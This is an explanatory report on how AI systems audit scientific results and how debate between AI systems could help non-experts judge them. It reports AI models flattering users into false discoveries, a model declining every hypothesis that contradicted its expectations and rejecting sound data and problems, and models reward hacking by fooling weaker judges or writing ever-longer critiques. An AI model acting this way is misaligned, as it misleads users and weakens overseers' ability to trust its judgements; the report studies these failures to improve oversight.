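The experts' corrections are good evidence because the experts had some reason not to admit their own mistakes. They knew Astra's answer when they rechecked, so they could have stopped looking for errors once they reached the same number, a kind of bias that blind analysis prevents. But an expert who corrects one error and then gets the same hard-to-guess number as Astra is unlikely to have another error left, unless Astra made it too. Shared errors are possible because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems.

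Astra also stood by its answers, but that is much weaker evidence. Without web access, it rejected two of the problems as unsolvable and was wrong both times. If the team had deferred to Astra, they would have thrown out two sound problems.

### Calculations, proofs and measurements

The physicists could settle these disputes because a well-posed question contains everything needed to determine its answer. An expert can derive the answer again without a laboratory, often in a day or less, and can find the line where the two solutions first differ. Correcting that line should remove the whole discrepancy. In measurement, by contrast, correcting the viscosity of air did not remove the whole error in Millikan's value for the electron's charge, and the BIPM's high value for the gravitational constant is still unexplained.

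Rederiving the answer does not help if the question is ambiguous. One CritPt problem asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two common spin conventions to use, and the choice changes the energy by a factor of four. The auditor could not call either answer wrong, and fixed the question by specifying the convention.

In mathematics, a computer can take over much of the checking. People or AI systems can write a proof in the programming language Lean, and a small program called the kernel then checks every logical step. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*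 (2026), dozens of AI agents under human direction wrote the 43.1-million-line Lean version in 24 days.

Formalizing the classification of finite simple groups in Lean exposed a flaw in a published argument for one of the key steps, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) describes a different route to the theorem. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. The Lean kernel has checked the new proof, so nobody has to take the AI agents' word for it.

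However, Lean does not check the published argument. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) note that an AI system translating a written proof can change its meaning until Lean accepts the translation. The theorem is then proved, but the written proof may still contain an error. They show such a mismatch between OpenAI's written and formal proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

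A mismatch does not prove an error either. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare Anthropic's Lean proof with the published papers. Many intermediate results differed, sometimes because the Lean version covered only the special case the proof needed. None of the differences Asher investigated was a mistake in the papers.

People also have to check that the formal statement is the one they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends a series of tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

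People who agree on what a proof contains may still disagree about whether a gap in it is an error. Axiom's software found that the economist Robert Aumann had stated an assumption in a 1976 theorem without proving it. *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) calls the proof broken, but when the Harvard economist Scott Kominers asked colleagues about the gap, they mostly replied that it made sense and that Aumann knew about it.

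### Wrong answers that nobody checked

The Yale audit probably missed many faulty questions. On four of the six tests, the auditors saw a question only if the grader had rejected every answer the model gave. The model had up to five attempts at each question in HLE and PHYBench, and one in PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics. It passed 252 of the 502 questions, and nobody checked those. They could include questions where the model's wrong answer matched a wrong reference answer.

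Such matches may not be rare. A guess on the electron question would have matched the reference answer one time in three. Models sometimes repeat mistakes from textbooks, and PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics draw on publicly available exercises, so the model may also have learned some wrong answers in training.

CMT-Benchmark gives an idea of how much an audit of only rejected answers can miss, because the auditors checked all 50 questions and found faults in 30. The model failed all four attempts on only 14 questions, so an audit of just those would have missed at least 16 of the 30 faulty questions. Some of the faults were missing assumptions that the model may have guessed correctly, so not all 16 are wrong answers that passed.

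The team never audited 104 of the 116 HLE questions it kept, because those had passed. Chandra and colleagues' check had a similar gap, because it began with answers that seemed to be Astra's mistakes. It would have missed any error that an expert and Astra both made.

This kind of selection also favours the AI system, because an auditor who looks only at rejected answers may find that some were correct but will miss any accepted answers that were wrong. Checking a random sample of accepted answers would fix this. If auditors checked 50 of the 252 and found no faults, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the accepted questions were faulty.

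### What the auditors saw before they judged

The auditors on the same four tests were physics PhD students. Before choosing a label, they saw the question, the reference solution, the model's response and an AI system's preliminary review. They did not judge blind, and the preliminary review could have biased them all in the same direction.

Two students independently reviewed 196 of the 250 questions and chose different labels for 56 (29%) of those. A third review settled the disagreements. The other 54 questions had only one reviewer.

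Most of these disagreements do not affect the main result. In 34 cases, one student blamed the question and the other blamed the grader, so neither blamed the model. In the other 22, only one student blamed the model. Even if all 22 were model errors, adding them to the 12 that the audit recorded would put the model at fault in 34 of the 250 cases, or 14%. Bias from the AI review is harder to rule out, because it would have made the students agree. The team could test for it by giving some students the two answers in random order, without the review and without saying which answer came from the model.

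The procedure for CMT-Benchmark and CritPt was better in this respect. Reviewers had to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution, and for CritPt they had to solve the problems themselves. But each problem had only one reviewer, and reviewers could use AI tools as long as they verified the results.

### How much a disagreement tells an overseer

An AI system's disagreement with a reference answer can show experts where to look. How often the reference answer is really wrong depends on how good the system is. Suppose that a share e of the reference answers is wrong, that the system never matches a wrong one, and that it gets a share a of the other questions right. The probability that the reference answer is wrong when the two disagree is then

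e / [e + (1 − e)(1 − a)].

If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, the reference is wrong in only 12% of its disagreements with a system that is right 60% of the time, but in 72% of its disagreements with a system that is right 98% of the time. Checking disagreements used to be mostly a waste of experts' time, but for closed calculations it no longer is.

Strong models still make mistakes that could look like discoveries. Ansari and colleagues examined 45 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol mostly failed even after the corrections. On one question, in three of four attempts, the model took a minus sign from a correct paper about a related but different quantity, and the sign did not apply to the question. If the model had been checking an accepted result, a mistake like this could have led it to propose a false correction and cite a sound paper for it.

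In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen mathematics papers in areas that interested him. The AI reported mistakes in five papers, and he confirmed all five by checking them himself. One was in a paper he had co-written.

The other search used Claude Opus 5.5 on astrophysics papers. A widely shared post said the model had audited 50,000 papers and found 872 major errors. According to *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026), most of those papers got only a superficial check for problems such as plagiarism, and all 872 errors came from 659 papers. That is an average of more than one major error per paper, which should have made readers suspicious. Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, checked a few claims about papers he knew and found serious mistakes in the AI's analysis. For example, the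 first "error" on the list was a statement that simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the statement was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, while the AI's correction relied on a calibration that specialists generally avoid using on its own.

Torrey chose papers he knew, so his findings do not give an error rate for the whole list. The project could have estimated one by asking specialists to judge a few dozen randomly chosen claims from the 872 before publishing the total. If 30 of 50 turned out to be the AI's own mistakes, readers could expect roughly 350 real errors instead of 872. This check still requires specialists who can recognise a generous but defensible statement, and for many claims there are few of them. That shortage is one reason researchers are testing whether debate between AI systems can help non-specialists judge.

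## Do AI systems notice when accepted knowledge is false?

GPT-6 Astra exposed errors in expert solutions because it had solved the same problems itself and people compared the answers. An AI system that comes across an accepted law while doing other work has no second answer to compare, and may miss evidence that the law is false. It may also declare a sound law wrong, sometimes because the user hopes to overturn it. Researchers have measured both failures, mostly with simulated or altered data for which they know the right answer.

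### Pretraining that hides new physics

Cosmologists train neural networks on simulated universes to estimate quantities such as the density of matter. Most simulations follow the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, because alternatives often take far more computation to simulate. In *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model*, Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network could learn new physics from fewer examples if it was first trained on ΛCDM simulations, a step called pretraining.

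One alternative gives neutrinos a mass, which the study's ΛCDM simulations set to zero. In ΛCDM, the quantity σ₈ describes how strongly matter clumps. Massive neutrinos and a lower σ₈ both smooth out the smaller clumps of matter, so their effects are hard to tell apart.

The team pretrained networks on 22,000 ΛCDM simulations, then trained them further on at most 1,400 in which the neutrino mass also varied. They trained other networks only on the second set. The input was a power spectrum, 79 numbers that describe how strongly matter clumps at different scales. A second version used a marked power spectrum instead, which weights regions by density and is much more sensitive to the neutrino mass.

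With the ordinary spectrum, pretraining cut the number of new simulations needed to reach a given total error almost tenfold. With the marked spectrum, the total error also fell, but the errors in the neutrino mass and σ₈ grew, most clearly when there were few new simulations. The total error alone therefore did not show that the networks had become worse at measuring the new physics.

The team then looked at which inputs the networks relied on. During pretraining, the networks had learned to attribute small-scale changes largely to σ₈. When neutrinos caused similar changes, the networks had to unlearn that link. Networks whose pretrained part the team had frozen could not unlearn it, and they performed worst.

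Pretraining did not always hurt accuracy, and for a modified theory of gravity it reduced the total error with no clear loss for any single quantity. The networks were small, so the study cannot show how large the effect is in a language model. The test was easier in one respect because the team had given the networks an output for neutrino mass. A network with outputs only for the ΛCDM quantities could not have estimated that mass, and would probably have given a lower σ₈ instead. Emory's dusty plasma networks had a similar limit, since their results could not depart from the laws of motion built into them.

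### Replacing a derived result with a textbook one

Language models learn accepted physics from text, and they can use a familiar formula when a problem calls for a different one. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models on QFT-Bench, a set of 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics. They had Claude Opus 5 sort the wrong answers by cause. In one category, the model followed a textbook result or convention instead of the problem's instructions or its own derivation.

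In one such case, the problem asked for a conserved charge and specified its normalisation. The Chinese model Kimi K3 derived the correct expression, but its final answer was wrong because it then multiplied the expression by e to make the first term the conventional electric charge.

Textbook substitutions made up 23% of the wrong answers from the better-scoring half of the models and 13% of those from the rest. The stronger models still substituted less often overall, because they made far fewer errors of every kind. Going by the published accuracies, substitutions accounted for roughly 1% of all answers from the stronger models and 4% from the weaker ones.

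The same habit can also produce correct answers. Opus 4.6 had to derive the central charge, a number that characterises certain quantum field theories. Its written working implied a value of 2, but it gave the correct formula, which depends on a parameter λ, and remarked that "many references confirm" the signs. If the references had been wrong, the model would have repeated their error and ignored the conflict with its own calculation. On average, 7.2% of the models' correct answers did not follow from the working shown, though the rate was close to zero for the strongest models. This figure is rough because human experts agreed with the AI judge on only 73% of the answers they checked for this.

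### A false hint about water waves

People can also supply the false belief. In *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations*, Zhou, Wadekar and Zaldarriaga (2026) asked agents for a formula for how strongly any number of water waves interact. The agents could test every guess with a program that calculates the exact answer for any allowed set of frequencies. The correct formula takes different forms in different regions of frequency, just as |x − y| equals x − y when x is larger and y − x when y is larger.

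Six agent setups each tried the task once with each of three prompts. One prompt included a false hint that a single ratio of polynomials holds everywhere, along with advice to avoid testing widely separated frequencies and the boundaries between regions, which are the most informative places to test. Another included a true hint that each region has its own polynomial.

| Prompt | Complete formula | Correct part of the formula | Hint rejected, no formula | Wrong |
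|---|---|---|---|---|
| False hint | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| No hint | 0 | 6 | – | 0 |
| True hint | 4 | 1 | – | 1 |

The exact calculations contradicted the false hint. Some agents then dropped it and found a formula for at least one region, but others went on fitting ratios of polynomials. Zhou and colleagues conclude that in the unsuccessful runs the prompt outweighed the numerical evidence. No agent found the complete formula without a hint either, which weakens the comparison. The study also had only one run per setup and prompt, and all the models date from before July 2026.

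Several agents without a hint failed because they tested their formulas only where their own assumptions held. OpenAI's Codex 5.5, for example, left out a rule that sets negative terms to zero before squaring them. For a case in which the correct value is

16² − (16 − 9)² − (16 − 9)² = 158,

its formula adds (16 − 9 − 9)², or 4, and gives 162. None of its 20 test points included such a case.

Zhou and colleagues then tried two teams, each with two agents that worked on the formula and a lead agent that tested it in regions the other two had not used. Both teams found the complete formula without a hint, although they also had more computing time. The lead agent could test the formula because it had a program that gave exact answers, which nobody has for a disputed constant such as G.

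### Evidence against a model's stated expectation

*DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how models handle conflicts between evidence and prior knowledge, mainly in the life sciences. The researchers first asked a model what it expected, such as whether a gene raises or lowers the risk of a disease. They then showed it evidence that contradicted its answer and asked for a hypothesis. Some of the contradictions were in the real data. For others, the researchers reversed or changed the size of a well-known effect and recalculated the statistics to match.

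Kimi K3 proposed a hypothesis that followed the evidence in 12 of 13 such cases. Claude Opus 5 did so in 62% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 21%. In every case, GPT-6 Astra declined to propose anything.

Astra usually gave a reason based on the data when it declined, and declining is not the same as rejecting the evidence. Its caution was partly justified because some of the evidence was false. A geneticist who saw a well-established effect reversed would first suspect a labelling mistake, much as physicists suspected OPERA's clocks. But a model that declines every time does not help an overseer tell a real surprise from faulty evidence. The behaviour also depends on the field, because Astra did follow conflicting evidence in a separate set of tasks on nuclear decay.

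### Worlds with altered laws

Another approach is to change a law in a simulation and see whether an AI system finds the new one. The best-known test of this kind is *NewtonBench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which has 324 tasks from 12 areas of physics. One altered law is

F = G′m₁m₂/r^1.5,

where Newton's law has r². In the easiest version, an agent chooses the masses and the distance and receives the force. If it doubles the distance, the force falls by a factor of 2.83 instead of Newton's 4, which gives the exponent away. In harder versions the law is part of a larger system with other, known equations, and the agent has to work backwards from the system's behaviour.

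*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), which uses the test, describes two scores. For symbolic accuracy, an AI judge decides whether the submitted formula has the same form as the true law, whatever the values of its constants. The other score measures prediction error on 5,000 new inputs:

√[(1/N) Σ (log(ŷᵢ + 1) − log(yᵢ + 1))²],

where N is the number of inputs, ŷᵢ a predicted value and yᵢ the true one. A formula with an exponent of 1.6 might predict quite well over a narrow range of distances, but its symbolic accuracy would be zero.

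*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) uses force laws that are stranger than one with a changed exponent. Agents have to infer them by releasing test particles and watching their noisy paths. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SciLaws-Bench, a test based on 118 problems in current research. Each problem adds new structure to a published formula. For example, a law for earthquake shaking gets a term for the energy that rock absorbs. Agents choose which inputs to query in a simulator with realistic noise, up to a fixed limit.

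An answer earns 0.25 for the right variables or trends, 0.5 for the published formula, 0.75 if it also has most of the added terms, and 1 for the complete law. An agent that ignored the simulator and submitted the published formula every time would average 50%. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged exactly 50%, Opus 5.5 59%, GPT-5.5 58% and GPT-6 72%. GPT-6 clearly finds some of the new structure, but its score is less than halfway from 50% to the 100% it would earn by recovering every law.

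In all these tests, the agent knows there is a law to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) instead places models in simulated worlds with altered laws, where they can move objects and build tools, but have no research task and no hint that anything is unusual. Only one of twelve models made any discoveries.

This is the best evidence on how much can be inferred when an AI system reports no error. Suppose one accepted value in twenty is wrong, and a system detects a wrong value one time in twelve and never raises a false alarm. If it reports nothing, the probability that the value is wrong falls only from 5% to 4.6%. A system explicitly asked to test the value would do better, but the result would still depend on whether the data contain any trace of the error.

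### Sound data rejected, better fits that are wrong

In some tests, AI systems wrongly reject sound data at least as often as they miss real errors. DISCERN uses the same instructions for data sets with planted defects and for sound ones. The eight models correctly accepted sound data in only 19 of 64 cases. Opus 5 accepted five of its eight sound data sets, while Astra accepted one but scored highest on the defective sets.

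If Astra questioned every faulty data set and seven-eighths of the sound ones, its doubts would carry almost no information. If 10% of data sets were faulty, only 11% of those it questioned would be faulty. The rates for individual models are very uncertain because there were only eight sound data sets per model (five out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 90%), but the low overall rate is harder to dismiss.

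A model may also propose a replacement law because it fits the data better. In another part of SciLaws-Bench, models try to improve on published formulas using real data, and a separate score measures whether their formulas make scientific sense. On a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more scientifically valid in only 54% of comparisons (counting ties as half), barely above the 50% expected by chance.

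Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EurekaBench*, found a similar gap on 26 research problems, each starting from observations that challenged experts' understanding. The best agents predicted new data almost as accurately as the human solutions (47.4% against 48.8%). But every agent proposed mechanisms that broke basic assumptions of the field on at least 10 of the 26 problems, and the human solutions never did. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the agents had four hours per problem and the human solutions came from published research. Still, an agent that reports a better fit than the accepted theory may have ignored a constraint that the theory satisfies.

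### Chatbots that endorse false discoveries

The best-documented cases of chatbots praising users' false discoveries date from 2025. In July, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on a man who had asked ChatGPT to find flaws in his amateur theory of faster-than-light travel. ChatGPT replied that the theory was sound, and he later needed hospital treatment for mania. In August, *The New York Times* described Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who spent about 300 hours over three weeks developing a supposedly revolutionary mathematical theory with ChatGPT. He asked more than 50 times for a reality check, and it kept giving reassuring answers. He gave up the idea after Google's Gemini, which had not been used in the long conversation, replied that it was almost certainly false.

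Such stories cannot show how often this happens. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) measured something close to it in *BrokenMath*, though in mathematics rather than physics. They altered competition problems to make their statements false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5 went along with the false statement 29% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.1 about 70%. Both models are now old, and models may be more likely to go along with a user's cherished theory than with a competition problem.

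Training towards approval can produce this behaviour even if nobody intends it. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people and reward models sometimes prefer a convincing answer that agrees with the user to a correct one.

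Training can turn raters' slight preference for encouragement into a strong tendency in a chatbot. Suppose raters who cannot check the physics choose the encouraging answer over the critical one 60% of the time. In the usual model of such choices, the difference in reward between the two answers is the logarithm of the odds, log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving the encouraging answer by e^(0.41/β), where β sets how strongly the developers hold it to its original behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 58. A chatbot that initially gave the encouraging answer half the time would then give it 98% of the time.

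In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. It later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

A chatbot's praise for a theory is almost no evidence that the theory is true if the chatbot praises false theories nearly as readily. Asking again in the same conversation does not help much, as Brooks found. In a new conversation, presenting the theory as someone else's or asking for the strongest objection removes some of the pressure to agree. The answer is still not independent, because the same model may repeat the same mistake in physics.

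### How much better newer models are

The table compares older and newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only one Anthropic model completed DISCERN.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in QFT-Bench | GPT-5.2: 79%; GPT-6.1 Sol: 100% | Opus 4.6: 85%; Opus 5.5: 99% |
| Recovery of altered laws in SciLaws-Bench | GPT-5.5: 58%; GPT-6: 72% | Opus 4.8: 50%; Opus 5.5: 59% |
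| EurekaBench problems where basic assumptions were broken | GPT-5.6 Sol: 17 of 26; GPT-6 Astra: 10 of 26 | Opus 4.8: 16 of 26; Opus 5: 15 of 26 |
| Followed evidence against its expectation in DISCERN | GPT-5.6 Sol: 21%; GPT-6 Astra: 0% | Opus 5: 62% |
| Credit for judging sound data in DISCERN | GPT-5.6 Sol: 46%; GPT-6 Astra: 42% | Opus 5: 71% |

Newer models are much better at calculation, and GPT-6's gain on altered laws is probably too large to be due to chance. But progress on altered laws has not been steady, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%, ten points below the older GPT-5.5. In DISCERN, Astra had the highest overall score of the eight models but did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures in the table. A model's skill at physics problems is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat a result that contradicts what it has learned.

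## Debate: can non-experts judge scientific claims argued by AI?

Allan Brooks found out his theory was wrong only when he took it to a second AI system. Debate makes a second system part of the procedure. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI system judges which is right. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single AI system that argues for an answer the researchers assigned to it.

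### How a debate narrows a dispute

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two systems receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A judge then picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that, in debate, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this claim as something to test for each kind of question.

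The opponents can narrow the dispute, so the judge does not have to hear every argument. Suppose a laboratory compares a steel kilogram with a platinum-iridium one and applies 64 corrections totaling 97.2 milligrams. An AI critic says the total should be 96.4 milligrams, an AI defender argues that the laboratory was right, and the judge does not have time to check all 64 corrections.

The defender must therefore give separate totals for the first 32 corrections and the last 32, say 95.1 and 2.1. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of these must also be wrong, and the critic must say which. The defender then splits that half into two groups of 16, and the critic picks one again. After six rounds, they disagree about a single correction. A million corrections would take 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers and checking long simulations.

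Suppose the last disagreement is about air buoyancy. The steel displaces 78 cubic centimetres more air than the alloy. The defender puts the density of the air at 1.200 milligrams per cubic centimetre, which makes the correction 93.6 milligrams. The critic puts it at 1.190, which makes the correction 92.8 milligrams, and points out that the laboratory's program assumed 20 °C although the temperature logged that day was 22.5 °C. At constant pressure, the density of air is inversely proportional to its absolute temperature, so the judge calculates 1.200 × 293.15/295.65 = 1.190 and decides for the critic. The judge did some addition, read one line of a log and checked one formula, but did not need to understand the other 63 corrections.

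Irving and colleagues also state the advantage in terms of complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. A judge who can do only quick calculations can answer few questions alone. With one adviser, the judge can also answer questions whose solutions are easy to check once found. With a long enough debate, the judge can settle anything that a computer with a reasonable amount of memory could work out, even if that would take the computer an astronomically long time. This result is about perfect debaters, not real AI systems. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge needs to inspect only a small part of what the debaters write.

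### When only an experiment can settle it

Now suppose the log does give 20 °C, but the critic claims the thermometer read 2.5 degrees too low. Nothing in the records can settle this. Irving and colleagues note that debate works only if the evidence debaters reveal cannot be a lie. For example, two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin came up heads if nobody sees the coin.

Somebody then has to test the thermometer or repeat the weighing in a vacuum. The debate has still helped by reducing a general doubt about the measurement to one fairly inexpensive check, but the judge should not name a winner yet. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a system for admitting ignorance if it can also show why the question is out of reach. The experiments with human judges have not tried this; they made the judges choose between two answers.

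### Ninety-two people and ten technologies

In the first test of debate, Irving and colleagues used a small neural network as a judge to identify handwritten digits. It was right 59% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 89% when two debaters chose the pixels. In early experiments in 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a long text. In later experiments, debate helped mostly when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see.

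*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for scientific claims. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as controlled nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. Non-experts recruited online as judges first gave their general view, for instance on whether anyone has ever built a supersonic aircraft, and about half of those in the debate experiment were wrong. The judges then chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

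In all, 507 people took part in five experiments, but each row of the table rests on fewer than a hundred.

| Condition | Judges | Right before | Right after | Changed to the right answer | Changed to the wrong answer | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 | 57 → 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 18 | 11 | 53 → 57 |

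Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate. Debate led 23 people to switch answers, 19 of them to the right one. Part of this gain could come from the low starting point, because random switching will mostly improve people's answers if most of them began wrong. But random switching would have moved only about 13 or 14 of the 23 to the right answer.

The final accuracy was only about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing, and the final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could easily be due to chance. Among judges who began with the wrong general view, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most still chose the wrong answer after the debate. The gain for the related question was not statistically significant.

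Carro and colleagues got better results by combining judges' votes. They sorted 216 people from three of the experiments into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and weighted each person's vote by their confidence. The groups' combined votes were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. With equal votes, the figures were 43.1% and 62.5%. Discussing the question in a chat room after reading the debate did not further improve people's accuracy.

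Voting can make judges' verdicts more accurate. If three judges are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right about 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time. Voting therefore makes a wrong verdict more likely on any question where the false side has convinced most people.

### Contested claims about COVID-19

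Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared debate with consultancy for judges who already had strong opinions. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They assessed claims about the disease, for example that cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, in 448 sessions of each method. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

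The consultant argued for the false answer in about half of its sessions. Judges ended up right 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued for the false answer. When it argued against a correct belief, half of the judges gave that belief up. The usefulness of a single persuasive adviser therefore depends largely on its honesty, which is a problem for anyone who asks one AI system whether a textbook value is wrong.

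Debate had a 15-point advantage over consultancy for people with mainstream views. For sceptics, the advantage was about 5 points, which could be due to chance. Sceptics improved by 7 points with debate and by 5 with consultancy.

### AI systems as judges

People cannot judge debates about every comment that an AI system makes on old physics papers, so researchers would like weaker AI systems to do some of the judging. Carro and colleagues found that debate did not consistently make AI judges more accurate. On the same statements, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79% (possibly by chance) and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. These models, all now superseded, probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn from a debate than the human judges did.

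Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, give a more useful account of when debate works. They tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, whose answers a computer can check. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. No model had to defend an answer it had not chosen, so the comparison with consultancy is fairer than in the experiments with people.

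Debate helped in three of the five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the score that Elasky and colleagues used, which counts correct and incorrect solutions equally, was 7 to 16 points higher than with consultancy, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. Rounds of rebuttal after the first critique added almost nothing. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points instead of taking its word for them. With only five pairings, this is a hypothesis, but it suggests a simple test that an overseer could run before relying on a debate about a measurement.

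Debate can also serve as a training method, as Irving and colleagues originally proposed. A system trained on a weak judge's verdicts tends to find wrong answers that the judge accepts, which is called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the trained model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as it learned to fool the judge, while with a critic it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap.

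In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate will probably lead to such tricks unless somebody restricts the players. A limit of up to 150 words prevented them, but it also stopped the critic from explaining subtle points, and many objections to a physical measurement would be hard to explain in so few words.

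### Arguments too long to find the flaw in

In the buoyancy example, the critic knew which half of the corrections contained the error, but an honest critic may know that a conclusion is wrong without knowing where the argument fails. This is the most serious theoretical objection to debate. Barnes and Christiano called it the problem of obfuscated arguments in *Debate update*, after running debates between people on physics questions in 2020.

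A dishonest debater can build such an argument without knowing where the flaw is. The debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true otherwise, then defends it with further claims of the same sort. After many steps, some of the claims are false, but neither side can tell which. The honest critic can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest critic could also say about a long argument that is sound. Checking a few steps helps little, because a judge who checks 20 of 200 steps at random will miss a single error 90% of the time.

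The dispute about OPERA's neutrinos had this form, although nobody was dishonest. Cohen and Glashow had a strong argument that the neutrinos could not be as fast as reported, but they could not say which of the timing delays was wrong. A debate in September 2011 would probably have ended with one side citing six months of checks and the other insisting that some error remained.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. An honest prover can win if it finds at least one stable way to break up the claim, meaning that small errors in the parts do not change the conclusion. An honest estimator wins on average without much more computing power than its opponent. The method does not help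 with true claims that have no stable breakdown.

### Conclusions that depend on many small judgements

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies this into a rule that a judge could apply. The critic may either dispute one of the smaller claims or object that the whole argument is too sensitive to single errors. If the critic shows that it is, the defender loses.

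In their example, a conclusion holds if a majority of the papers in a field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the defender says 66 support the conclusion. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the defender's 66 claims are wrong. A critic who checks one of those 66 at random has a 26% chance of finding a false claim, and one who checks ten has about a 95% chance. But if the defender claims only 50 supporting papers, a single mistake can overturn the majority, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. Under Li and colleagues' rule, the critic can simply object to such a narrow majority.

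The method also works when each small claim rests on smaller ones. If each claim rests on 99 others, there are 970,299 claims three levels down, but a critic who picks at random in the right proportions reaches a false one about once in 64 attempts. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses only people's answers and assumes nothing about how they reach them.

A single precision measurement nearly always fails this test. OPERA's conclusion depended on a long list of delays, and a 60-nanosecond error in any of them would have overturned it. OPERA's claim would have lost under the rule, but so would a correct measurement that rests on one apparatus. A value supported by several different methods would do better, since it can still hold if one of them is wrong. The rule would force the defender of a revision to look for independent checks.

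The judge still has to count those checks. A critic who examined Millikan's five values for the viscosity of air one at a time might have objected to none of them, although all were wrong.

### Biased judges and selective truths

Much of the theory assumes that the judge settles the last small question correctly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examines how a system learns when some of the judge's verdicts are wrong. In ordinary machine learning, a few wrong labels cause roughly as many extra mistakes, but wrong verdicts in debate can cause many more. The paper constructs problems in which a system would make d mistakes during training with a perfect judge, but makes at least some constant times d × k if k of the verdicts are wrong. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how common they are in practice.

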